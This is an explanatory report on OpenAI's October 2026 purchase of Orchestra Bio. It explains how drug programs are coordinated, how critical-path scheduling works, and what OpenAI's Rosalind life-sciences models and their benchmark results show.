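# OpenAI's Purchase of Orchestra Bio and the Move of AI Labs into Drug Development

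## How a drug is developed and who coordinates the work

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had bought Orchestra Bio, a small company whose software helps drug makers coordinate drug development. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had bought another biology startup, Coefficient Bio, in April. Both AI companies already offered models that answer research questions. With these deals, they may also be moving into software that helps run drug programs for client companies, though it is unclear how far.

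A drug program is all the work on one candidate medicine. It starts with drug discovery, which means finding a biological target and a molecule that acts on it. The rest is drug development, which consists of safety studies, manufacturing, human trials and regulatory filings. A biopharma company, which may be a biotech firm with a dozen staff or a drug maker with a hundred thousand, owns the program and is responsible for it to the regulator. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the rules call the company responsible for the program the sponsor.

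### From target to approval

A target is usually a protein whose activity causes or sustains a disease. Biologists gather evidence that changing this activity would help patients, and chemists or protein engineers then search for a molecule that changes it. Most molecules fail early. For every drug that the FDA approves, some 5,000 to 10,000 compounds are dropped, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *From Lab Bench to Bedside* (2014). Often one company finds a molecule and another brings it to market. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) reports that 65% of large drug makers' newly approved drugs came from outside the company, mainly from biotech firms. A program can therefore change owners partway through, and its records have to be transferred too.

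Discovery ends with a candidate, a single molecule that looks worth the cost of formal testing. In the preclinical studies that follow, toxicologists give animals increasing doses to learn which organs the drug harms and at what dose, while pharmacologists measure how the body absorbs and clears it. Many companies hire a contract research organization (CRO), an outside firm that runs studies, to do this work. According to FDA's *IND Applications for Clinical Investigations*, the sponsor must be able to conclude from the resulting reports that the proposed human trial is reasonably safe. Under US rules, the kind and length of the animal studies depend on the planned trial, so a change in the trial can make a finished animal study inadequate.

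Work on manufacturing continues throughout the trials, because later trials need more of the drug and the regulator eventually wants a description of the commercial process. A laboratory can make a few grams of a compound by methods that would never work in a plant, so someone has to develop a process that yields the same purity in every batch, in a form that patients can take. Small companies rarely own a plant, so they usually pay a contract development and manufacturing organization (CDMO) to do this.

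Before testing the drug in people in the US, the sponsor files an investigational new drug application, or IND. FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application* lists three parts: the animal studies, the manufacturing information, and the plans for the trials, with details of the doctors who will run them. Three groups of people who may never meet produce these parts. The agency reviews the application within 30 days (Li, 2022, *Preparing an IND submission*) and can block the trial with a clinical hold if the risk to participants seems unreasonable.

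Human trials then follow in three phases. Phase 1 tests mainly for safety, generally by giving rising doses to a small number of healthy volunteers. In phase 2, a small group of patients with the disease takes the drug, and researchers look for an effect and a suitable dose. Phase 3 repeats the test at the chosen dose in a larger group. A 2024 review, *Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung*, describes this traditional scheme. However, Chancellor (2024) notes in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, an analysis for the data company Citeline, that companies increasingly enroll patients in phase 1 to look for early signs that the drug works, so they can drop weak candidates before the expensive trials. Hospitals and clinics treat the participants. A CRO often does much of the other work, and one firm may cover every phase. IQVIA, for example, offers services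 from phase 1 through the regulatory submission to studies after launch, as described in its *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026).

If the trials succeed, the sponsor asks FDA for approval. For most drugs, it submits a new drug application, which contains the animal and human data, the analyses and a description of the manufacturing, according to FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions*. FDA reviewers then decide whether the drug is safe and effective enough to sell. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (2026) reports that most new drugs approved in 2016 were supported by three or more trials, but 69.4% of those approved in 2024 were supported by only one. When an application depends on a single trial, a delay in that trial delays the application.

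### How long it takes and how often it works

In the table below, the times for discovery, preclinical work and review come from The Scientist's *Understanding the Drug Development Process*. The pass rates for discovery and preclinical work are older estimates reported in a 2016 review, *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*. The trial times are medians from *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018), calculated from records of 21,143 compounds. The pass rates for trials and review are Chancellor's figures for 10,954 programs between 2014 and 2023.

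| Stage | Typical time | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | about 6 years | 51% |
| Preclinical work | 2–3 years | 69% |
| Phase 1 | 1.6 years per trial | 47.3% |
| Phase 2 | 2.9 years per trial | 28.0% |
| Phase 3 | 3.8 years per trial | 55.0% |
| Regulatory review | 6–12 months | 91.8% |

Adding up the trial times does not give the length of a program, because sponsors run more than one trial per phase (2.8 on average in phase 3, by Wong and colleagues' count), sometimes at once and sometimes with gaps between them. The length also depends heavily on the disease. In the same data, the median time in the clinic was 13.1 years for cancer drugs and 5.9 to 7.2 years for other drugs.

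OpenAI says that developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years on average, from target discovery to US approval. It gave this range in the Orchestra announcement and, six months earlier, in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), which launched its biology model. Fierce Biotech's *OpenAI launches biotech-specific AI model dubbed GPT-Rosalind* attributes the range to PhRMA, the US drug industry's trade group. Independent work agrees reasonably well. Schuhmacher and colleagues cite an average of 14 years from first idea to launch, including 8 to 10 between the first human dose and approval. The most recent industry data suggest that the low end of OpenAI's range is optimistic. IQVIA puts the median length of clinical development alone at 10 years in 2025, and Applied Clinical Trials (2026) gives 8.9 years for 2024 and 9.7 for 2023. Adding the eight or nine years in the first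 two rows of the table would bring a median program to about 18 years, though this sum is rough because the figures describe different sets of drugs.

The other number that accompanies OpenAI's launches is a success rate. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* gives the 10-to-15-year figure and adds that only one in ten drugs entering clinical trials wins approval. Chancellor traces this benchmark to a 2014 article that found 10.4%. Later updates from the same database put the rate at 9.6%, then 7.9%, and most recently 6.7%.

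Other researchers get higher figures, largely because they count differently. The Citeline figures come from multiplying together the shares of programs that pass each phase. Wong and colleagues instead followed each program from start to finish, and where a drug had phase 1 and phase 3 trials on record but no phase 2, they assumed it had passed phase 2. They got 13.8%, but only 6.9% when they applied the multiplication method to their own data. Schuhmacher and colleagues compared the number of active ingredients that 18 large companies took into trials from 2006 to 2022 with the number of new drugs that the FDA approved. The company average was 14.3%. This method counts an ingredient once, however many diseases the company tries it in, so a drug that fails in four diseases and succeeds in a fifth counts as a success, while Citeline's method would also record the four failures.

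One in ten is therefore a fair round number for a range of about one in 15 to one in seven. Individual companies vary more widely, from 8.1% at AbbVie to 22.8% at Amgen. Novo Nordisk, which has a partnership with OpenAI, has a rate of 20.7%, though this is based on only six approvals from 29 ingredients.

Better organization has limited power to improve these odds, because it cannot make an ineffective molecule work. Many molecules prove ineffective in phase 2, where the table shows the steepest drop. Companies also stop programs for commercial reasons. Chancellor names poor market prospects as a leading reason for stopping, and argues that companies should welcome an early stop because it frees money for better candidates. How soon a company can decide to stop depends partly on how quickly its decision-makers get the results, the costs and the remaining timetable.

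### What a program manager does

The program manager puts those things together, though titles vary, and in a very small company the chief executive may do it. The manager keeps the plan (which tasks must finish before which others can start), the budget, and a list of risks with what the company would do about each. The manager does not usually run experiments and often has no authority over the people who do.

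A simple example shows why the plan needs constant attention. Suppose a small company wants to file its IND in September. The CRO will deliver the toxicology report in June, the clinicians will finish the trial plan in July, and the CDMO will have stability data showing that the drug does not degrade in storage at the end of August. The company can't file until it has all three, so a two-week delay at the CDMO would push back the filing and the first patient's dose, while the same delay at the CRO would not. Planners call the longest chain of dependent tasks the critical path, because it determines the earliest date the project can finish. Now suppose the clinicians decide to treat patients for three months instead of one. The animal study may be too short to support that. If so, a longer one has to start, and the toxicology report now determines the filing date. The CDMO has no reason to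 know this and may keep paying for overtime to meet a deadline that no longer matters.

A real program involves hundreds of tasks, and the information about them is scattered. The finance department has the invoices, the clinical department has the enrollment figures, and each contract organization keeps its own records and reports on its own schedule. OpenAI says teams work across departments and outside partners on disconnected systems. Besides collecting the information, people have to read through it, because much of what matters is in prose. A study can finish on time and still produce a finding, forty pages into the report, that changes the next study. Orchestra Bio's profile for an October 2025 industry summit in Boston, b2match's *Orchestra Bio*, gives two examples of this work: reading scientific reports to judge whether a program has reached a milestone, and comparing actual spending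 with the budget. The company says this kind of work takes weeks of manual effort.

Managers usually keep timelines and budgets in spreadsheets and copy them into slides for the meetings at which executives review the programs. According to the trade publication World Pharma Today, someone must update every affected spreadsheet by hand when a trial result or regulatory guidance arrives, the reasons for past decisions often go unrecorded, and someone must rebuild the model to work out what would happen if one late-stage drug failed. Even a drug maker with about 100,000 employees ran its research reviews on hundreds of spreadsheets, according to a case study by the software firm Planview.

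The established alternative to spreadsheets is project and portfolio management software, which holds the plans, budgets and dates of many projects and shows how they depend on each other. OnePlan's *Run your entire portfolio of assets, indications, programs, and products* describes one such product for drug makers, with views for research, manufacturing, preclinical, clinical, regulatory and commercial teams. People have traditionally had to enter the information themselves, so the plan can go out of date just as a spreadsheet can. Most of these complaints about spreadsheets come from companies that sell a replacement, so they are better evidence of what the work involves than of how much time it wastes.

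### Three kinds of AI help

AI can be used at several points in a drug program, and the differences between them matter for judging what OpenAI and Anthropic have bought. For example, a toxicology report might show liver damage in rats at the highest dose.

A scientist might use a model for *answering a scientific question*, such as whether the damage is specific to rats or likely to occur in people. The model draws on published papers and databases, and the scientist can check the answer by reading the same papers. Much of what OpenAI offered with GPT‑Rosalind in April 2026 was of this kind, including synthesizing evidence and generating hypotheses.

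The scientist might instead hand over the raw measurements and ask for a new estimate of the safe dose, or for the design of a follow-up study. This task, *carrying out an analysis or experiment plan*, calls for an AI agent, a model that works through many steps with software tools and limited human input. A colleague can rerun the analysis, and a laboratory can try the experiment. A later release, OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026), moved further toward such agents by combining stronger coding and tool use with knowledge of medicinal chemistry and genomics.

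In response to the same report, the program manager has to work out whether the IND date still holds, which contracts need changing, whether the CDMO has to make more of the drug for another study, and who has to approve the cost. This is *coordinating a program*, and Orchestra Bio built its agents to help with it. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio*, that the agents monitor studies, track timelines and pick out likely delays.

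Coordination requires less biological knowledge from a model than the other two tasks, but much more access to company information. Published papers don't include a CDMO's latest updates to its client. The software needs the company's plans, budgets, contracts and contractors' reports, and it needs them continuously for years, whereas a literature question takes an afternoon. Mistakes are also harder to catch. If an agent overlooks a dependency between two studies, its plan looks normal until the planned date passes. The software still needs some knowledge of biology, because it must distinguish a harmless liver finding from a serious one to judge whether the September filing is at risk.

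## The Orchestra Bio purchase and how its software works

OpenAI plans to combine Orchestra Bio's team and technology with Rosalind, its models and tools for life-sciences research. The company wants scientists to be able to make discoveries and manage the work of turning them into treatments. Mills, whom OpenAI told first, describes the aim as building agents that can connect scientific findings with the decisions and next steps that follow.

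The companies did not disclose the price. OpenAI set no release date for the planned tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Acquires Orchestra Bio to Develop AI Tools for Drug Programs* (2026). Neither Mills nor EconoTimes reports what will happen to Orchestra's existing customers. A drug program can run for more than a decade, and a company that keeps its plans and budgets in Orchestra would have to rebuild them elsewhere if OpenAI withdrew the product.

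Mills sees the purchase as part of an effort by OpenAI and Anthropic to expand beyond coding and cybersecurity. Several investors told Axios that, now that AI companies are selling shares to the public, much depends on whether they can win business in other industries. Orchestra's software is meant for program managers and executives as well as scientists, so it could help OpenAI reach more of a drug company's staff.

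OpenAI's January 2026 purchase of Torch was a different kind of deal. Torch made an app in which patients manage their own health data, according to its law firm, Fenwick, and its team joined the consumer service ChatGPT Health. Reports of the price conflict. *OpenAI Acquires Healthcare Tech Platform Torch for $60M* (Bowden, 2026) gives a price of $60 million, based on CNBC's reporting, but TechInformed's *OpenAI buys health data startup Torch* cites a report by The Information of about $100 million in equity.

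### The company

Chief executive Ashoka Rajendra and Andy Xu founded Orchestra in San Francisco. The jobs sites Simplify and Hotfix list its founding year as 2022, while Built In's *Orchestra* lists 2021. Orchestra's job ad *Senior Backend Engineer* (January 2026) describes the founders as early leaders at Benchling, which sells software for recording experiments and managing laboratory data.

According to the same ad, Orchestra had just come out of stealth with $20 million from 8VC, Andreessen Horowitz, Insight Partners, Definition and Haystack. Simplify dates the main funding round to 2025 and says the company took on debt in 2026, without giving an amount. It also says the staff grew 18% in a quarter, to 20 by July 2026. That implies about 17 people three months earlier, the number Built In gives, so the two sites may have counted at different times.

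Companies often buy firms as small as Orchestra Bio mainly to hire their staff, which is known as an acqui-hire. That could be much of the reason OpenAI bought it. OpenAI says it is taking the technology too, though it may rewrite much of the code to fit Rosalind.

It is hard to tell who used the software. Orchestra described its customers only by field: neurodegeneration, cancer, metabolic disease and biomanufacturing. Simplify, citing another database, mentions pilots and dozens of "design partners", companies that try an early version and help shape it, often without paying full price. An event page on Luma lists Rajendra as a speaker alongside managers from Accent Therapeutics, Nimbus Therapeutics and Pheon Therapeutics, but doesn't identify any of these companies as a customer.

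### What the software reads and what it hands to people

The software first has to work out where a program stands. Some of this information is in fixed fields, such as the amount on an invoice or the planned end date of a study, and ordinary code can copy it. The rest is in prose, such as study reports. In its job ad, Orchestra said it wanted to use language models to "infer scientific progress and risks from unstructured data" of this kind. Suppose a milestone requires that animals show no serious toxicity at ten times the planned human dose. A person or a model has to find the right doses in the report, convert them to a human equivalent, and judge whether the findings at those doses count as serious.

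The ad lists experience with retrieval-augmented generation as a plus. In this technique, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question, then gives them to a language model along with the question. The model can then answer from a company's private reports, and a reader can check the answer against those passages. The search is the weak point, because if it misses a paragraph about liver damage, the model may write a fluent summary that leaves the damage out.

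The qualifications in the ad also include experience connecting software to models from OpenAI, Anthropic or similar suppliers. Orchestra therefore probably relied on other companies' models and focused on building the system around them. If so, OpenAI gained planning software and people who know how biotech companies work, but few if any new models.

Orchestra says its platform connects science, operations and finance. It has not published the design, but a common approach is to store each study, contract and filing as a record in a database, along with the links between records. A toxicology study would then be linked to the CRO's contract, a line in the budget and the IND that depends on its results. When the study's end date changes, the software can follow those links and list everything else that may have to move. The ad fits this approach, since it lists deep expertise in PostgreSQL,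 a widely used database for linked records, and an understanding of systems where one change causes many others. EconoTimes also reports that users can see which other tasks a change might disrupt.

Financial records can also help show whether a study is on schedule, because many contracts set payments at particular points in the study. If a CRO normally sends a bill on the day dosing begins, and no bill has arrived two weeks after the planned date, dosing may not have begun. Someone who could see both the invoices and the study plan would have a reason to call the CRO, while a finance clerk would see only a missing invoice.

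The agents then keep checking these linked records for changes. The tasks Mills lists for them, such as tracking timelines, all involve monitoring. API Evangelist's *Orchestra*, an entry in a catalog of software companies, also lists managing CROs. EconoTimes reports that when something changes, the agents assemble the relevant information and possible responses for scientists and program leaders, who remain responsible for the decision. For example, after a bad toxicology finding, an agent might produce a page with the finding, the tasks that depend on it, and the cost and length of a follow-up study. People would then decide whether to run the study, lower the dose in the trial or stop the program.

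Neither Orchestra's ad nor EconoTimes specifies whether an agent can change a date in the shared plan without approval. An unapproved change would matter even if people controlled every purchase and scientific judgment, because other teams book staff and factory time by the plan's dates.

Managers can also use the software before anything has gone wrong. The ad describes tools for comparing paths to market by time, money and technical risk. A company with one molecule and two possible diseases could compare a quick trial in a small market with a slow trial in a large one. Much of the output depends on users' estimates, above all of the chance that the drug works. Section one showed how much even the industry-wide averages for that chance vary.

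### How much of this is documented

Almost every description of the software comes from Orchestra, OpenAI, or a site that summarizes one of them, and outsiders have had few ways to check these descriptions. When API Evangelist examined the company in September 2026, it found a marketing site, a blog and a web application for customers, but no public documentation and no public API (an interface that lets other programs exchange data with the software). It gave Orchestra 6.1 out of 100, a score that measures only how much a company publishes about its interfaces, not how well its product works.

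The best-supported claim is that Orchestra keeps plans, spending and dependencies in one system, because the descriptions agree on it and the technology is ordinary. Automated reading of reports is less certain. Current models can read a report, but none of these descriptions gives an error rate, and a tool that misses one serious finding in fifty may be worse than a slow human reader. The job ad also presents this work as a challenge for the new engineer, so parts of it may have been unfinished in January 2026. Orchestra is also said to reduce the risks that derail good science, but this is a sales claim. Supporting it would require comparing delays or failures in programs with and without the software.

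The sources also differ on whom the software connects. Simplify presents it mainly as a tool for working across companies, used by CROs and CDMOs as well as biotech firms. Orchestra wrote mostly about scientists, program managers and executives within one organization. The difference affects how early the software can detect a problem. An agent can react the same day if the CDMO's engineers enter their progress directly, but if they send the client a monthly report, the agent has no data to act on until it arrives.

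### Critical path and slack

The critical path method, which shows whether a late task will delay the whole project, predates Orchestra. Engineers at the chemical company DuPont and the computer maker Remington Rand developed it in the late 1950s, and planning programs have long done the arithmetic automatically. The manager lists each task, how long it should take, and which tasks must finish before it can begin. Each task starts once all the tasks it depends on have finished. Applying this rule from the first task to the last gives the earliest possible finish for the whole project.

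Working backward from that finish gives the latest date each task could start without delaying the project. The gap between a task's earliest and latest start is its slack. Tasks on the critical path have no slack, so every week lost there delays the finish by a week. A delay to any other task delays the project only by the amount it exceeds that task's slack.

The following schedule is hypothetical. A small company wants to begin its first human trial. It needs FDA's permission, which depends on a toxicology study, and a supply of the drug from a CDMO. Work on both begins in week 0. A batch must pass release tests of its identity, strength and purity before anyone can take the drug. The schedule rounds FDA's 30-day review to four weeks.

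| Task | Waits for | Length (weeks) | Starts | Ends | Slack (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology study | – | 24 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Toxicology report | Toxicology study | 8 | 24 | 32 | 0 |
| IND drafting | Toxicology report | 4 | 32 | 36 | 0 |
| FDA review | IND drafting | 4 | 36 | 40 | 0 |
| Clinical batch | – | 20 | 0 | 20 | 12 |
| Release tests | Clinical batch | 6 | 20 | 26 | 12 |
| Shipping | Release tests | 2 | 26 | 28 | 12 |

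The trial depends directly on the FDA review and the shipping. The review ends in week 40 and the drug arrives in week 28, so the trial can start in week 40. The toxicology work is the critical path, and the three manufacturing tasks share 12 weeks of slack. If the batch takes ten weeks longer than planned, the tests and the shipping share the remaining two weeks of slack.

Now suppose the batch fails in week 20, and the CDMO starts a remake four weeks later. The remake runs from week 24 to week 44, the release tests end in week 50, and the drug arrives in week 52, 24 weeks late. FDA's review still ends in week 40, but the trial has to wait for the drug. The trial starts only 12 weeks late because the original schedule had 12 weeks of slack between the drug's arrival and the end of the review.

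The critical path has also moved. Manufacturing now determines the start date, while the toxicology work has gained 12 weeks of slack. If the company is paying the CRO extra for a fast report, it can stop. The clinics that planned to enroll patients in week 40 need to know before they assign staff. Project software that stores the dependencies will calculate the new dates immediately once someone has entered the failure and the start of the remake. It usually won't account for the rush fee or the clinics' staffing unless someone has entered those too.

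### What an agent could add

An agent might save time between the failure and the remake. During those four weeks, the CDMO investigates the failure, someone orders raw materials, and the two companies agree on who pays and on a date when the plant is free. An agent could spot the failure in the CDMO's message, work out that the lost time exceeds the slack in the schedule, find the contract clause on failed batches, and prepare the choices for a meeting the next morning. Since manufacturing is now on the critical path, each week saved brings the trial forward by a week.

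Better coordination after the failure could recover at most four of the 12 lost weeks. Even if the remake began the moment the batch failed, making, testing and shipping the drug would still take 28 weeks, so it would not arrive until week 48. Finding the problem earlier could save more. If a test in week 10 showed that the batch was going wrong, and the remake again began four weeks later, the trial would start only two weeks late. To avoid any delay, the remake would have to begin by week 12, so with the same four-week gap the company would have to learn of the problem by week 8. An agent can help find the problem earlier only if the CDMO takes the measurements and shares them while the work is under way.

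| Illustrative case | Drug arrives | Trial starts | Delay (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | Week 28 | Week 40 | 0 |
| Batch fails in week 20, remake starts in week 24 | Week 52 | Week 52 | 12 |
| Batch fails in week 20, remake starts at once | Week 48 | Week 48 | 8 |
| Problem found in week 10, remake starts in week 14 | Week 42 | Week 42 | 2 |

The company also should not always take the fastest option, because the investigation is meant to stop the same fault from ruining the second batch. If the company skipped it and the second batch failed in week 40, a third batch started four weeks later would arrive in week 72, and the trial would be 32 weeks late. An agent can lay out these dates, but chemists have to work out why the batch failed, and quality staff have to decide whether the process is ready to run again.

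Scenario tools could also be useful before the failure. The company could order a backup batch in week 12, which would arrive in week 40, just in time. Suppose a batch costs $1 million, one in ten fails, and an unneeded batch is worthless. Over ten such programs, the company would waste $9 million on nine unneeded backups. In the tenth, the backup would save 12 weeks at no extra manufacturing cost, because the company would have had to pay for a remake anyway. Assuming the backup doesn't fail, ordering it makes sense only if a week of delay costs more than $750,000. A manager can do this sum in a spreadsheet, but it is harder to collect the price from the contract, the failure rate from the CDMO and the cost of delay from the finance department. A system that held all three would make that easier, though the failure rate would still be a guess if the CDMO had made the drug only twice.

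The task lengths in a plan are also estimates, and a schedule that uses a single number for each tends to be too optimistic when a step depends on several lines of work. If two independent lines of work each have an even chance of finishing by week 40, the chance that both will be finished by then is only one in four. Some planning programs account for this by simulating the schedule thousands of times with randomly varied task lengths. An agent could improve on this by basing the range for each task on how long a CRO's past studies took, if the company had enough records of them.

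Orchestra could face competition from Benchling, Microsoft and Smartsheet, which Simplify says could add similar functions to their products. Many companies already own Smartsheet's spreadsheet-like planning software. Enjamb Labs, a startup, promises more than Orchestra does, claiming in its launch post on Y Combinator's *Enjamb Labs* page to run the entire drug program from discovery to FDA approval. Its founders complain that drug companies depend on closed systems such as Benchling, Veeva, Medidata and SAS, with no standard way to connect an AI agent. They have a product to sell, but if they are right, any company that wants to coordinate a program with agents faces the same obstacle. If an agent can't read the trial database, someone has to export the enrollment figures for it, as they would for a spreadsheet.

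Even with full access to the data, an agent can get the answer wrong if the plan is missing a dependency. In the example, the IND depends only on the toxicology report. Suppose the regulatory team also intends to include the release-test results for the clinical batch, but nobody has recorded this. The omission doesn't affect the original schedule, because the tests end in week 26, six weeks before drafting begins. After the failure, though, the tests on the remade batch end in week 50. Drafting then runs to week 54 and FDA's review to week 58, so the trial starts 18 weeks after the planned week 40. An agent working from the recorded plan would tell everyone to prepare for week 52. It might find the missing dependency by reading the draft IND or the regulatory team's meeting notes, which ordinary planning software cannot do. Otherwise, someone on the regulatory team would have to notice it.

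## Rosalind, the OpenAI product that Orchestra Bio joins

To find a dependency hidden in a draft IND, an agent needs access to the plan and enough biological knowledge to interpret the draft. OpenAI was already selling products that supply this knowledge before it bought Orchestra. Its product page, *Rosalind*, presents Rosalind as a brand consisting mainly of the GPT-Rosalind model and Rosalind Workbench, a workspace that connects models to scientific tools.

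### From free preview to paid product

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| April 16 | Research preview of GPT-Rosalind for approved US companies, with a free plugin for everyone |
| May 29 | Rosalind Biodefense, for vetted developers and US government partners |
| June 3 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a second plugin, and access for approved organizations worldwide |
| September 11 | End of the model's research preview |
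| October 5 | Published prices take effect |
| October 15 | Sponsored access for academic labs |
| October 20 | Purchase of Orchestra Bio |
| October 30 | System card for GPT-Rosalind-6 |

In April, OpenAI argued that GPT-Rosalind would be valuable at the start of research, where better targets and hypotheses would improve all the later work. Customers could try it without using up their credits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*.

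OpenAI made the June model by further training GPT-5.5, then its flagship general model, on life-sciences data. Outside biology, the two models are about equally capable, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) introduced the newest version ten days after the Orchestra purchase. Customers apparently see this version as GPT-6 Rosalind Research.

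Few customers can use that model. OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels of access, both requiring OpenAI's approval. The Research level gives a limited set of organizations access to GPT-6 Rosalind Research. The Discovery level, meant for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, still runs on the 5.5 model.

OpenAI publishes its rates on its API pricing page and on separate rate cards for ChatGPT customers, who pay by credits or by tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). GPT-6 Rosalind Research has its own rates, while Discovery customers pay the 5.5 rates. Charging by use suits a scientist who asks a few long questions a week, but an agent that reads every message about a drug program would run up charges every day, even when nothing important happened.

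Two of the additions to Rosalind serve users outside the drug industry. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* covers public health and pandemic preparedness, and its *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* covers university research. Orchestra is the first addition aimed at the people who manage a drug program.

### The model, the plugins and the Workbench

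Scientists can use GPT-Rosalind in ChatGPT, through the API, or in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing and running code. Most of the scientific tools are in Codex. A plugin for Codex contains instructions and code for particular kinds of work, so the model doesn't have to work out which database to search or which program to run.

The Life Sciences Research plugin connects models to more than 50 public databases, literature sources and biology tools, including AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and BindingDB, which records how tightly molecules bind to them. The second plugin, Life Sciences NGS Analysis, handles data from next-generation sequencing, which reads huge numbers of DNA or RNA fragments at once. According to Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026), the plugin passes each request to a subagent for that type of analysis. One subagent checks data from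 single cells. It sets quality thresholds based on the data, records which cells it removed, and warns the user if a program it needs is missing.

Rosalind Workbench puts such tools into guided workflows, with viewers for sequences and protein structures. At launch it covered three sequencing tasks: checking raw files, measuring gene activity across a whole sample, and measuring it cell by cell. The user checks the inputs and approves the analysis plan before the run, then inspects the quality measures and saved files. The Workbench is still in research preview, although the model no longer is.

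Anyone with Codex can use the plugins with OpenAI's general models, and the Workbench doesn't require GPT-Rosalind either. In *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life-sciences research, says that GPT-Rosalind has deeper knowledge for interpreting results but that the workflows "will run well with GPT-5.5". Orchestra's agents could probably use a general model for invoices and meeting notes and GPT-Rosalind for toxicology reports.

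### One research task, from question to review

For the June release, OpenAI demonstrated how the parts work together. In the demonstration, a scientist wants to know which mutations in a tumor could guide treatment. The data come from a liquid biopsy, a blood sample that contains fragments of DNA shed by the tumor. Other software has already processed the sequencing data, so the scientist starts with records of mutations.

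The scientist first asks the NGS Analysis plugin to explore the records. It produces an interactive notebook, a document that combines code, charts and text. The charts show which cancers are in the data and which genes are most often altered. The notebook also shows how samples changed over time and picks out mutations found in only a small share of the DNA fragments. Such a mutation could be a sequencing error or an early sign that the tumor is becoming resistant to a drug.

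The investigation then narrows to KRAS G12C. KRAS is a protein that helps control when cells grow, and in the G12C mutation, the amino acid cysteine replaces glycine at position 12. The Life Sciences Research plugin adds sourced information about the protein, the drugs that inhibit it, and how tumors become resistant to them. The scientist can use the viewers to look at position 12, compare it with the same position in related proteins, and see the pocket where an inhibitor binds.

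Finally, GPT-Rosalind proposes options for follow-up work based on the evidence. Every step and file remains available, so an expert can trace a recommendation back to the records behind it. The first step probably deserves the closest review, because if the model mistakes a sequencing error for a mutation, all its later output may be accurate and well sourced but irrelevant to the patient.

OpenAI chose a favorable example. KRAS G12C is among the most studied mutations in cancer, so public databases contain plenty of information about it. With a little-known target, the model would find less information, and the scientist would have less to check its output against.

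### Recent scores in medicinal chemistry

OpenAI's most recent drug-discovery test is MedChemBench, which it released on November 20 in *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*. The details here come mainly from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI's MedChemBench Tests Whether AI Can Really Reason Through Drug Discovery*. The test has 99 questions based on 117 papers and patents. Most questions describe a point in a past project, with a target, some compounds and some results, and ask the model to interpret the evidence or choose what to do next. The model gets one attempt, without tools.

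GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, earned 84.5% of the available credit overall. GPT-6.1 Sol earned 82.0%, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2%. Astra's score varied widely by task. It earned 95.4% for working out molecular structures, but only 50.4% for ranking and choosing compounds and 47.0% for predicting numerical properties.

Two of the questions show the difference. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026), describes one in which the model had to assemble a molecule from three given pieces and keep an 18-atom ring. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all ten runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol built a 15-atom ring and failed in all ten. This question has one right answer, which a chemist can check by counting atoms. The other question concerned compounds that block PRMT5, a protein studied in cancer research. In the real experiments, one compound worked in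 cells at a lower concentration, while another crossed cell barriers more easily and broke down more slowly in a liver-enzyme test. A chemist has to predict such trade-offs before deciding which compound to spend more money on.

OpenAI says the results don't establish whether models can discover drugs or improve decisions in the lab. Some of the source papers may also have been in the models' training data. Neither Faisal nor 凤凰网 gives a score for GPT-Rosalind, so the test doesn't show whether the specialized model still outperforms the general ones.

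Four days later, OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which reports laboratory evidence of binding to five targets among proteins designed by GPT-6 models. These results are stronger evidence than a test score because nobody could have known them in advance, but a protein that binds its target is still far from being a medicine.

### What specialization added

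The clearest comparison between GPT-Rosalind and a general model dates from June, when OpenAI tested GPT-Rosalind-5.5 against the model it was trained from.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Change in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSciBench (research tasks) | 25.7% | 36.1% | not given |
| LabWorkBench (laboratory procedures) | 55.8% | 63.2% | −5.3% |
| MedChemBench, June results | 25.1% | 27.5% | −7.2% |
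| GeneBench (genetic data analysis) | 20.4% | 21.6% | −31% |

The gains were largest on broad research tasks and laboratory work, and small in chemistry and genetics. In chemistry, a newer general model seems to help more than specialization. GPT-6.1 Sol beat GPT-5.6 Sol by almost 24 points on the November version of MedChemBench. In June, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 beat GPT-5.5 by 2.4 points. The June and November scores may not be on the same scale, so only the gaps within each test can be compared, and only roughly.

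The product page advertises performance per token, which makes the gains look larger, and gives an increase of 53.7% for GeneBench. The June figures produce almost the same number, because accuracy rose by about 6% in relative terms while token use fell by 31%, and 1.06 divided by 0.69 is about 1.54. Most of the increase therefore comes from using fewer tokens. That lowers the bill if the price per token stays the same, but the model still got nearly four in five problems wrong.

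LifeSciBench is the most informative benchmark about everyday research. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) describes 750 tasks written by 173 scientists with industry experience. A typical task resembles a request to a colleague, and more than half come with material such as figures, tables or sequence files. For each task, experts listed about 25 things a good answer should contain. A model passes if it earns at least 70% of the points. Jiao told Buntz that OpenAI had GPT-5.5 grade the answers against these lists. Buntz also notes that the comparison left out Anthropic's Claude models.

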